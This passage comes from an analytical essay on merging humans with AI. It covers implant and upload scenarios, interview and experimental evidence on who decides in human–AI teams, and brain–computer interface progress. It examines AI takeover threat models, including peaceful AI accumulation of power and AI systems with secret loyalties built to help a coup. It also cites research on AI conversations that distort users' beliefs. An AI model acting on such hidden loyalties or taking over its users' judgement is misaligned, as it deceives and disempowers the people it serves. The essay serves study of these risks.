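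The scores are invented, and a supporter of merging would dispute the 2s. If both lawyers scored 5 when both had implants, each would still choose one, but both would end up better off. Literacy seems to be like this. Someone who cannot read is at a disadvantage among people who can, yet nearly everyone gains from living among readers. Implants would probably have both shared and competitive benefits. An implant that helps Ana cure a disease benefits Ben too, whereas one that only helps her win clients from him does not. The original table applies more closely the more people merge to keep up with one another.

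Surveys suggest that most people would prefer the outcome where nobody has an implant. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2021 about brain chips that would let people process information much faster and more accurately, 56 per cent thought widespread use would be a bad idea for society and 13 per cent a good one. Twenty per cent wanted such a chip themselves and 78 per cent did not. The survey asked people in one country about an imaginary product, before most people had used a chatbot, so opinion may have changed. The answers are also a poor guide to what people would do, because someone who would rather that nobody had a chip may still get one when her colleagues do. Such opinions could matter more in a vote, where people choose for everyone at once. This fits Jedlička's point that public attitudes can turn into coalitions and change the course of a technology.

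Consent also has to cover what happens later. The basketball players in Bales's example can leave the team, and presumably could get rid of a coach who betrayed them, but members of the joined mind cannot leave. A person's free decision to join probably cannot justify power over her for the rest of her life, particularly when that power can change what she wants. If she later said she was happy, she would be speaking from a mind that the merger had helped to form. She also cannot consent for her children, who will live with the result.

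### Four tests and four cases

The definitions in this debate rely on four tests: where the power-holders came from, how they got power, who is in control now, and whether the result is good. *How plausible are AI takeover scenarios?* combines the last two, defining a takeover as a scenario where AI systems make the most consequential decisions and have goals that are not desirable by human standards. Strangely, under this definition, a benevolent machine that ruled forever and gave humans no say would not have taken over. It seems clearer to treat who rules and whether they rule well as separate questions.

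The table shows the result of each test for the three cases from the beginning and for Barnett's society. The results for the implant case are for a version in which everyone in high office has an implant like the citizen's.

| | Origin of the power-holders | Method | Who steers | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Implant case** | Undecided: part human, part AI | No seizure, if they chose freely | Humans, if they can use the override well; otherwise AI | Unclear |
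| **Upload case** | No AI takeover, at least at first | Unclear whether others agreed | Uploads | Depends on what the uploads have become |
| **Joined-mind case** | Undecided: many humans and an AI | No seizure if all joined freely, but no exit | The whole, not any one member | Unclear, and its own report is weak evidence |
| **Barnett's society** | Takeover, if AIs outweigh uploads | No seizure | AIs | Depends on the AIs' goals |

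In the implant case, ancestry doesn't settle whether AI has taken over, and the method of transferring power was legitimate, so the answer depends on whether officials can meaningfully override the AI. They are still in charge if they understand its reasoning well enough to reject it when they should, and the implants are then a very powerful form of augmentation. If they accept whatever it proposes because they cannot judge it, AI has taken over, even though no rule was broken, humans still sign every decision, and an official's decision to overrule the AI would stand.

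Judged by ancestry, the upload case is not an AI takeover. If the uploads forced biological humans out of power, the seizure resembles a coup by one group of people more than a revolt of machines. This judgement assumes that the uploads are continuous with the people they came from, which some philosophers deny. It also becomes harder to defend as the uploads rewrite themselves. Once an upload has replaced its inherited motives and judgement with modules that engineers designed, calling it human describes its history but gives very little information about who rules. For the biological humans who remain, the loss may be just as great whether or not the uploads count as human.

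The joined mind is the hardest case, because each human has lost power but it is unclear whether an AI has gained it. No member can veto a decision or leave, so no individual controls the mind. If human wishes still determine its aims, humans collectively have some control, much as a nation can have a policy that no single citizen chose. If the AI settles every conflict and decides which wishes count, it would be more accurate to say that the AI rules. To distinguish these possibilities, we would need to know what would happen if the AI part wanted one thing and the human parts another. Neither the members' consent when they joined nor the mind's own opinion helps to distinguish them.

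Barnett's society contains no merger except for its uploads. It is the clearest takeover of the four, although a peaceful one, because AIs with their own aims hold most of the wealth and offices, and humans do not control them. Nobody broke the law, which is relevant to whether the AIs wronged anyone, and a good future would be a reason not to regret the takeover, but humans would still not be in charge.

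Even this verdict is unreliable if it rests on ancestry. Suppose that the AIs hold 55 per cent of the power, uploads 40 per cent and biological humans 5 per cent. Under Carlsmith's 2024 definition, this is a takeover, but it would not be if the AIs and uploads swapped shares. Biological humans hold 5 per cent either way, and the two societies might be much the same for them unless the uploads still share their concerns.

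## Who decides in a combined human and AI

Whether officials with implants would still be governing depends on whether the human part of each official can overrule the AI part when it should. Nobody can test this directly, because nobody has merged with AI. The evidence comes from people with brain implants that contain very little AI, and from people who use capable AI without an implant. A merger would combine an implant with capable AI, so each kind of evidence leaves out something important.

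### What implant users say about control

*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six people with severe epilepsy from the first human trial of a seizure-warning implant. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, and software that had learned each patient's patterns estimated when a seizure was likely. A handheld unit displayed the warning, and the patient could take medicine, go somewhere safe or carry on as before.

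Four of the six patients felt more in control of their lives. One felt able to take up new activities such as cricket, and another could bake and bathe without fear. A fifth ignored the warnings and "kept on doing my own thing". The sixth had coped with epilepsy by pretending she didn't have it, which she couldn't do with a device that was "always beeping and always red". She felt she had no control over what she was going to do, and became depressed.

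The implant had no power over these people because it only warned them. Their feelings of control therefore differed much more than their actual control did. The person who ignored the device gives the clearest evidence that a user could refuse its advice, but did not mention feeling empowered.

One of the four who felt more in control said the device had been "like an alien at first", but that in time "it became me". Musk predicted that an added AI layer would feel like part of oneself, and her account suggests he may be right, even about a device that does very little.

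*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) describes what can happen when such a device is taken away. Researchers interviewed one participant over six years. With the implant she felt more capable of acting, and after surgeons removed it she suffered lasting trauma. According to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she was Rita Leggett, an Australian who had lived with severe epilepsy since she was three. NeuroVista, the company behind the trial, had run out of money, and she had not wanted to give up the implant.

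People who join such trials often agree in writing that surgeons will remove the device at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Consent in flux* that this agreement can be valid when the patient signs it but still not settle the matter years later, because she could not have known what living with the device would be like. They compare it to an advance directive, which doctors do not normally enforce against a competent patient who has changed her mind. They want trials to treat leaving the research and giving up the implant as separate decisions. The same reasoning would apply to someone who agreed to a permanent merger and later wanted to leave it.

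Deep brain stimulation goes further than a warning device because it changes brain activity, and some versions also record it. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain, and an implanted unit sends current through them, often to treat Parkinson's disease. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 Parkinson's patients with stimulators. Patients who had felt more alienated by the illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes two forms of this estrangement. Some patients felt powerless, as if they were getting worse as people, while others felt they had recovered parts of themselves that the disease had taken.

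Many patients are not troubled. Those in *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* tended to feel that they had become more themselves. One called himself a cyborg and was surprised when his doctor insisted that he was a person. In *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, a study of six patients and five caregivers, the patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before their illness, but still far from who they wanted to be.

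These are small studies of seriously ill people, and they rely on what patients say about themselves, which can be wrong. *Becoming more oneself?* cites a study that tested 40 Parkinson's patients before surgery and three months after it. Close relatives thought the patients had become less likely to think before they acted, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged. The relatives may have been mistaken, but if they were right, the patients had not noticed a change in their own judgement.

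People may also take responsibility for things a machine did. Zhao and Lin describe interviews that Kögel and colleagues held with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the system carried out a wrong command. One got cross with himself for not concentrating. He might have been right, since poor concentration does affect a BCI, but other researchers have warned that such devices can give users an illusion of control. A person in a close merger might similarly regard the AI's decisions as her own, even if she had no part in them.

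The closest existing device to an implant that acts on its own judgement is an adaptive stimulator, which adjusts its current automatically in response to brain activity. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the people asked, all of whom work on these devices, raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought that patients would mind automatic control of a tremor less than automatic control of their mood, which is closer to who they are. *Using brain-computer interfaces* reviews a study in which fifteen people with ordinary stimulators discussed a similar idea. Some welcomed it, while others feared that it would distort their sense of self or that people would hold the device responsible for the patient's actions.

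None of these devices has plans of its own, so we cannot learn from the interviews whether a person could resist an AI part that did. But the interviews do show that we should not judge who controls a merger by how it feels.

### An implant connected to an AI agent

In 2026 Neuralink connected a brain implant to an AI agent, a program that carries out computer tasks by itself. Infobae's *Neuralink logra que una persona se comunique por teléfono mediante señales cerebrales* (2026) describes the prototype, which came out of a 72-hour session at the home of a man in a trial for people who cannot speak. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by an instruction. The implant records the brain signals from his attempt to speak, and a computer decodes them into words. Grok, an AI model made by Musk's company xAI, then carries out the task without further help.

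According to CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink had tried the new features with only one participant and had not published figures on how accurately the system recognised commands or how reliably it connected to Grok. The demonstration therefore shows that the arrangement is possible but provides little evidence of how well it serves the person using it.

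People with Neuralink's implant can move a cursor by thought and use it to play chess, according to Business Today. Someone who plays this way chooses every move. If he instead told an AI agent to win the game for him, he would still choose the goal but would leave the moves to the agent.

Suppose he silently asks the agent for a train ticket to his sister's town on Friday. He has decided where to go and on which day. The agent decides which website to use, which train to book, whether the cheaper fare is worth the loss of a refund, and perhaps how much of his personal information to hand over. He may not care about any of this. But if he had told it to "deal with my post" or "manage my savings", he would have chosen very little of what it did.

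His control depends less on the implant than on the software around it. If the agent shows him the ticket and waits for approval before paying, he has nearly as much control as if he had bought it himself. If it pays first, he can only object afterwards. Both would be true if he had typed the instruction instead.

The implant does make it harder to tell which words a person wants to send. Participants previously had to press a button to start and stop the decoding of their speech, whereas the new system detects from brain activity when someone is trying to speak. This is a great help to a person who is losing the use of his muscles, but software now has to separate the words he wants to send from those he is only thinking about, which the button used to do. A mistake matters more when the words are an order to an agent that will act on them.

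Bradford Smith, another Neuralink user, has the paralysing disease ALS and cannot speak. In 2025 he announced that he was typing with his brain. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that he moves a cursor by thought, and that Grok suggests things for him to say and drafted some of his replies on the social network X. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* notes that this makes it harder to distinguish what Smith means to say from what Grok proposes.

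Smith can reject a draft and write his own reply, but that takes longer, so he has a reason to accept a sentence that is close to what he meant. This may be well worth it for someone who would otherwise say very little. But if he accepts thousands of such sentences, the opinions his friends know him by will be partly Grok's.

Both arrangements are still augmentation, since Grok's suggestions reach the user on a screen. In a true merger, the AI might help produce the instruction as well as carry it out, and then no one could separate the human's contribution from the AI's by looking at who gave the order.

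### Teams of people and AI

There is far more evidence about people who work with AI through a screen. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 would mean the average score in one condition was one standard deviation above the average in the other.

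People working with AI did considerably better than people working without it, by 0.64, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When the human was better alone, the combination outperformed the human by 0.46, but when the AI was better alone, adding the human reduced performance by 0.54. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making a decision, while tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

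A person can make a good AI's decisions worse by overruling it. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and the person checking it overrules it 20 times. If she corrects 6 mistakes and replaces 14 right answers with wrong ones, the team gets 82 right. To improve on the AI, she has to be right more often than it is in the cases where they disagree, which is much harder than being right fairly often overall.

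Supporters of merger should find these results worrying, since they suggest that competition would push people to stop overruling their AI long before anyone removed the human part for being slow. But the woman in the example lowers the team's score because her decisions take effect, so the results do not show that the human lacked control. A checker who approved everything would score 90 but would no longer be deciding anything. This would look like an improvement in a study that measured only performance.

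In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation. In 2005 two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that also included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which positions the computers should examine and which computer's analysis to trust. Kasparov concluded that a good process could matter more than a strong player or a strong computer.

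Such teams have since lost their advantage over programs playing alone. The human can still overrule the program, but doing so usually makes her lose.

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis predate today's AI models, so newer studies are a better guide. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, gave 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble a product-development task. Individuals who used AI did about as well as pairs who didn't. This fits the more hopeful findings about creative tasks, but the study didn't test AI working alone, so we cannot tell how much the people contributed.

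Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested AI models both alone and with human users in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, which was no better than people using their usual methods. Users left out symptoms or missed the right suggestion when the model made it.

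Musk's faster link might solve part of this problem, because an implant could pass on symptoms that a user forgot to type, but it would not help her recognise the right answer. An AI layer could recognise it for her, but then the pair would do better because she was deciding less. This study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be much better at asking for the information they need.

### How AI changes its users' judgement

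A person can have the final say and still follow the AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give right answers on some puzzles and wrong answers on others. They consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the problem but did not remove it.

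These people were free to refuse the advice. They could have solved the puzzles with a few minutes' thought, and many would have done better if they had. This is probably the closest existing evidence on the citizen in the implant case, who can override any conclusion her AI reaches. It suggests that she would often accept a wrong answer even when she could have caught it. Still, people care much less about puzzles set by strangers than about their own jobs and votes, and they may be more careful with those.

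AI can also change what people want to say. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants given a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side and, in a survey afterwards, to agree with it. Bradford Smith uses Grok in much the same way, but to talk to people every day.

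Laboratory experiments cannot show how often this happens in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or taking actions that did not fit their values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, of distorted value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and of actions that did not fit the user's values in about 1 in 6,000. In some cases the AI wrote whole messages to a partner or relative, which the user seemed to send word for word.

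These rates are low, but people talk to AI often. At the average rate, someone who had ten conversations a day could expect nearly three a year with a severe risk of false beliefs. The risk would not be spread evenly, since it was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The study measured the potential for harm and did not track what happened to users. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer but can also see conversations that outsiders cannot.

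Users also tended to rate riskier conversations higher. A company that trained an AI layer to please its owner might therefore unintentionally train it to take over her judgement. A chatbot's user can close the window and ask a friend, but an AI layer that took part in all its owner's thinking would also take part in her decision about whether to ask anyone else.

### Control from outside

The company that supplies the AI may have more power than either the AI or the person who uses it. Existing implants show how dependent a user can be on the manufacturer. Second Sight, an American company, sold an artificial retina that sent signals from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes in the eye. Strickland and Harris (2022), in the IEEE Spectrum article *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported*, reported that more than 350 people had received one. The company stopped making it in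 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in 2020. Users could keep the implant, but had nowhere to go for upgrades, or for repairs if it failed, as one woman's had some years earlier in a New York subway station.

Second Sight and NeuroVista both ran short of money, and people lost an ability they had come to rely on. Second Sight wasn't trying to control its customers, but a company that wanted something from them could threaten to withdraw support. That threat would be far more serious if the device did most of its users' thinking.

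*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* raises the question of who should own a device, and the AI that runs it, once they have become part of someone's body. On many accounts, an implant that is fully integrated with its user counts as part of the person, like an organ. A manufacturer that kept its rights over the software would then own part of how that person thinks. The paper argues that companies and consumers should not be the only ones to decide whether healthy people merge with devices in this way.

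Control of many AI implants could let a small group rule a country. A dictator normally needs soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. If most of them had implants from the same supplier, whoever controlled the supplier might make refusal rare by changing which arguments they found convincing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn about a related possibility, AI systems with secret loyalties. These systems seem to serve their users but are built to help someone else seize power. An owner would find such a loyalty in her implant very hard to detect, because she would be using the implant to look for it.

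This would be a human takeover, not an AI takeover, because the AI parts would be doing what the rulers wanted. The difference affects the remedy, since aligning the AI better would only make the devices more obedient to the rulers.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* tentatively argues that AI would rule less badly than a human who seized power. It argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers train AI to be kind and honest, and can monitor it more closely than anyone can monitor a person. The essay notes that the comparison should be between a human and an AI that have both chosen to seize power. Such an AI would probably have turned out differently from what its developers wanted, but such a human would be more likely than most to be vengeful or sadistic. The argument relies heavily on AI remaining as pleasant as it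 seemed when the essay appeared, and the essay notes that future training may reward success at tasks more than good character.

The distinction between human and AI rule would be less clear if the rulers had implants too. Suppose a company's directors steer a million officials, and the directors' own AI layers do most of their reasoning. We would then have to ask whether the human or the AI part of each director makes the decisions, and knowing who owns the company would not answer that.

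The law has begun to deal with some of this. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and information from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator, Guido Girardi, through a headset he had bought. Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed protections the next year. In November 2025 UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which Zhao and Lin describe as the first of its kind. It includes principles to protect mental integrity and people's freedom to make decisions about their own minds, but it does not bind governments.

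Much of this law, particularly in the American states, governs what a company may learn from someone's brain. A merger would also raise the question of what a company may put into it. Privacy rules might stop a manufacturer from selling a record of a user's thoughts about an election, but still let it send her an update that changes how her AI layer weighs the arguments. A right to mental integrity could cover the update, depending on how courts interpreted that right. Some scholars want new "neurorights" to protect against such changes, including a right to psychological continuity. According to Zhao and Lin, another scholar, Bublitz, objects that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already protect people against the main threats.

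Rules about leaving are less developed. China approved an invasive brain-computer interface for clinical use in March 2026. The country's research guidelines let participants withdraw at any time, but Zhao and Lin point out that they do not say what should happen if someone wants to leave a study and keep the implant. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant, and Zhao and Lin fear this could encourage hospitals to treat removal as the normal outcome.

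*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* considers transhumanists who may not want protection and would gladly share all their brain data or let a machine decide for them. A liberal state would usually let adults take such risks with their own minds. But the paper adds that people who have merged with technology may raise issues that affect every citizen. A judge who lets a company's AI do her reasoning also makes a choice for the people she sentences.

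### What would count as the human part deciding

For the human part to be in charge, a person must be able to refuse what the AI proposes, understand it well enough to know when to refuse, reverse a decision that turns out badly, and leave the merger. The evidence is much stronger for some of these abilities than for others.

Patients can now ignore a warning, and the people in the AI experiments could reject any answer, but it is doubtful whether users will want to refuse. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, 53.8 per cent of participants gave reasons at the outset for not wanting to control their own stimulation, and 76.9 per cent did six months later. They trusted the medical team, were satisfied with how the stimulator was working, or feared harming themselves. These are sensible reasons, so an unused override does not show that someone has lost control,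 though it does not show that she has kept it either.

Reversal works well when the user knows what the right result would have been. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes an implant that turns a man's attempted speech into words. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, knew what he had meant to say, so he could rate each sentence and correct it with a cursor. Over almost 23 months he rated 79 per cent of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct. Someone whose AI layer recommends an investment or a law has no such answer to compare the recommendation with, and she may discover a mistake too late to undo it. Replacing brain tissue would be even harder to reverse.

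Separation from a device can already harm people, which weakens their freedom to leave. Leggett was harmed by losing an implant that she wanted to keep. People can also lose the skills they would need to manage alone. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall. If the AI was responsible, experienced specialists became worse at working alone within months. A person who had shared her thinking with an AI for twenty years might be free to disconnect it but unable to cope without it.

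Understanding has the least support, and the other abilities depend on it. People accepted wrong answers even to a puzzle they could have solved themselves, and a superintelligence would be answering questions the owner could not. It might explain its answers clearly, but the owner would still need some way to tell a sound explanation from a merely persuasive one.

We could at least test whether the person is deciding before trusting anyone with such an implant. Testers could plant 100 errors that matter in her work in the AI's advice and count how many she overrules. They would also need to count how often she overrules good advice, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors. If she caught 80 and seldom overruled good advice, there would be a good case that she was deciding, but if she caught only 5, her approval of the decisions would be very weak evidence of that.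 The test becomes harder to run as the AI improves, because the testers need to know the right answers, and beyond a certain point they could get them only from another AI.

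## Whether merging could arrive before superintelligent AI

Even a merger that left the human part in charge could protect people from superintelligent AI only if it came in time. By then, implants would have to make healthy people much better at thinking, surgeons would have to be able to fit them safely in very large numbers, and people would have to want them. The deadline may come before superintelligence exists, because people might find it hard to take power back from AI systems that already held most of it.

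Brain implants have improved quickly in the past few years, but mostly at reading instructions from the brain, which may be the part of a merger that helps people least in keeping up with AI.

### How an implant decodes movement and speech

When a nerve cell fires, it produces a brief electrical pulse, or spike, that a nearby electrode can pick up. Neuralink's implant is about the size of a coin and has over 1,000 electrodes on dozens of filaments, each thinner than a hair, according to Fortune (2024). A surgical robot places the filaments in a brain area that controls movement. Cells there can still fire when a paralysed person tries to move, even though the signal no longer reaches their muscles.

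Software called a decoder turns the spikes into commands. In a typical training session, the user tries to move a cursor towards a series of targets while the computer records which cells fire. The decoder learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements, and can then estimate the intended movement from a new pattern.

The guesses get worse over time because the recorded signals change, for example when an electrode shifts slightly. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that Neuralink's participants had been spending an average of about 55 minutes a week recalibrating their decoders.

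Speech decoding works similarly, except that the person tries to talk. Most systems first decode phonemes, the separate sounds that make up words, and then use a language model to assemble them into a likely sentence. If the signals fit "bat" and "pat" equally well, the surrounding words usually show which was meant. Zhang et al., in *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding*, trained a single network to turn brain activity directly into sentences, and cut the word error rate for such systems from 24.69 per cent to 10.22 per cent.

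### Neuralink's latest results

In October 2026 Neuralink announced that people in its trials had used their implants for more than 50,000 hours. It had trained a model to find recurring patterns in the recorded brain activity, without anyone labelling what each stretch meant. Some participants then needed ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

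The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* also reports that Neuralink moved a model from one participant to another, left 99 per cent of it unchanged, and found that it outperformed the second person's existing decoder. If this works for most people, new users could start with far less training, which would be important for a device meant for billions of people.

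Neuralink also claimed a record for cursor control of 11.32 bits a second, up from 10.39. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Picking one square from a grid of 1,024 takes ten bits, so the new record would mean slightly more than one correct choice a second on such a grid. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat (2026), the company says that this exceeds "the performance of most able-bodied people", but nobody has checked that comparison independently. As Chip.pl points out, laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, so their scores are hard to compare.

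Later that month Neuralink reported that one participant had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of using its speech system. According to *«Телепатия»* (2026), the system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and an error rate of 5.8 per cent, or about four wrong words a minute at that speed. Academic teams had already made much of this progress. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* describes a 2021 decoder with a vocabulary of 50 words and a 2023 decoder with 125,000, though the 2023 decoder got about a quarter of words wrong.

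These Neuralink figures come from the company, and the speech result comes from a single person. Even if they hold up, they show people regaining abilities lost to illness or injury. This is very valuable, but healthy people can already talk and use a mouse. None of the figures measures whether an implant helps anyone reason better, remember more or have better ideas.

On 30 October Musk wrote that within a few years the implant's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing", according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). Whether this is possible depends on how fast people can think of what to say.

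### Writing into the brain

To write into a brain, a device has to change what the brain's cells do. An electrode can pass a small current that makes nearby cells fire, which can make the person see a flash of light or feel a touch. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which this artificial touch helped someone control a robotic arm.

A decoder can learn from examples because the user knows which way she is trying to move the cursor. Engineers trying to write an idea into her brain would have no equivalent examples. They would need to know which of her cells represent the idea and how those cells connect to everything else she knows, and she could not tell them.

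Jiang argues that skills would be especially hard to write into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on the size of her hands, the strength of her fingers and years of correcting mistakes by ear, so copying her brain activity into someone else's brain would not produce a second pianist. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas, which a merger would need more than physical skills to keep up with AI.

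### Ten bits a second

The case for a faster link depends on the brain having much more information to send than the mouth and hands can convey. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process only about 10 bits a second, whatever they are doing, although their senses take in about a billion.

They measure how fast a person makes choices that affect the result of a task. A quick typist might hit ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. Pressing a key harder adds nothing, because the text stays the same. The Transmitter mentions another of their examples, a teenager who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds. Specifying one of the cube's roughly 43 quintillion arrangements takes about 65 bits, so the rate was roughly 5 bits a second. *On the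 molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* explains that the larger figure comes from the 6 million colour-sensitive cells in one eye, which each send about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total.

If the estimate is right, implants are already close to the limit. At six characters per word, including the space, and about one bit per character, 75 words a minute is about 7.5 bits a second. A faster implant might bring a paralysed person up to the speed of conversation, and Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that it would do about as well as a phone call. For a healthy person, a better link would save only the time she spends typing or talking. If she thinks about a decision for 20 seconds and takes 10 to type it, even an instant link would make her only one and a half times as fast, because she would still need the 20 seconds to think.

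Paradromics, which makes a competing implant, disputes this in *Why Brain Speed Doesn't Limit BCI Potential*. The company calculates that controlling the body takes about 465 bits a second, assuming 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each, and ten updates a second. Choosing one of ten positions takes about 3.32 bits, and 3.32 × 14 × 10 is about 465.

This figure would be right if a person chose the position of every joint separately, ten times a second. But someone who decides to pick up a cup makes one choice, and the movements of her shoulder, elbow and wrist mostly follow from it. The company is more convincing when it argues that people want to experience things as well as get them done. Someone with a paralysed arm may want to feel herself throw a ball, and a robot that throws it when she says "left" is a poor substitute. That is a good reason to build high-bandwidth implants for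 patients, but it doesn't show that the implants would help anyone keep up with AI.

Paradromics' *Think Fast* also claims an information rate of over 200 bits a second for the company's device, measured in sheep listening to tones. The result suggests that electrodes can carry far more than 10 bits a second, but the information was about the tones, not about anything the sheep had decided.

A better objection is that Zheng and Meister measured only information that passes through the body. People might have a much faster inner stream of plans and ideas that never leaves the brain. Jiang accepts that this is possible, and that nobody knows how fast such a stream would be, but gives a reason to doubt that it is thousands of times faster than speech. Mammals' brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their main rhythms run at similar speeds. One suggested explanation is that brains have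 to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all mammals. A brain that evolved to run a body may have had little use for making decisions far faster than the body could act on them.

Jiang also points out that an implant can read more than its user means to send, such as a word she considered and rejected or an action she was about to take and then stopped. More electrodes would produce more of these signals, and someone would still have to decide which of them count as hers. If she has to confirm each one, her own speed limits the output again. Software that guesses for her could remove that limit, but then it is less clear that she is producing the output.

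The estimate counts more against the idea that a human could keep pace with an AI than against the idea that she could steer it. Ten bits are enough to choose one plan out of a thousand, and a person can do that in a second if she already understands the plans, but understanding them takes longer. Her eyes already take in vastly more than she can use, so a device that sent even more information to her senses would not help much. A useful device would have to help with whatever happens between seeing and deciding, and nobody knows how to build one.

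### Growing more brain

A different approach is to add brain tissue instead of a faster connection, using organoids, which are small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) uses a mathematical model, with no experiments, to compare three ways of keeping up with AI: a brain–machine interface (another name for a BCI), added organoids, and both together.

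In the model, a natural brain can process an amount of information Φ. A machine can add any amount to this, but Kitamura assumes that a person truly consents to a decision only if her own brain does the processing that makes the consent valid. Φ limits how fast she can exchange information with the machine, so there is a limit to how much she can meaningfully agree to, however powerful the machine becomes. Organoids raise this limit because they count as part of her brain, but Kitamura also assumes that larger organoids put her identity at greater risk. If she uses both, the machine can supply some of the extra capacity and the organoid can be smaller.

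In the model, AI's ability grows exponentially. It first overtakes the natural brain, then the brain with a machine attached, and after that only people with organoids can compete. The middle stage, when a person with a machine attached is still ahead of AI, lasts three of AI's doubling times if the machine can usefully raise her capacity eightfold before she reaches the limit on consent, and about ten if it can raise it a thousandfold. Ten doublings take about a decade at one a year, and less than three and a half years at three a year.

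Kitamura concludes that the combination is the best option, but the model implies a trade-off between consent and identity. The limit on consent depends on the combined size of the brain and organoid. A small organoid keeps the risk to identity low but also keeps that limit low, so someone who wants to go on understanding what she agrees to must keep growing the organoid, which increases the risk. The model also counts only organoids as a threat to identity, whereas Schneider worries about chips. And it assumes that organoids can grow without limit, though they would need a blood supply and space. Kitamura leaves the speed of progress to future work, so the paper doesn't establish whether organoids would be ready in time.

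### Merge Labs and Subsense

Two newer companies hope to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. OpenAI announced on 15 January 2026 that it was joining the first investment round of Merge Labs, which wants to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence". Altman co-founded the company "in a personal capacity" with researchers including Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. TechInformed cites reports that the round raised about $250 million and valued the company at roughly $850 million.

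Merge Labs plans to use methods that reach deep into the brain, such as ultrasound. SiliconANGLE (2026) traces the company to a project at Forest Neurotech, a non-profit research group whose device images the brain with ultrasound and covers more of it than electrodes can. This kind of imaging is usually slow because it tracks changes in blood flow, which lag behind nerve cell activity. OpenAI expects the new interfaces to have much higher bandwidth, but its announcement gives no measurements or product date.

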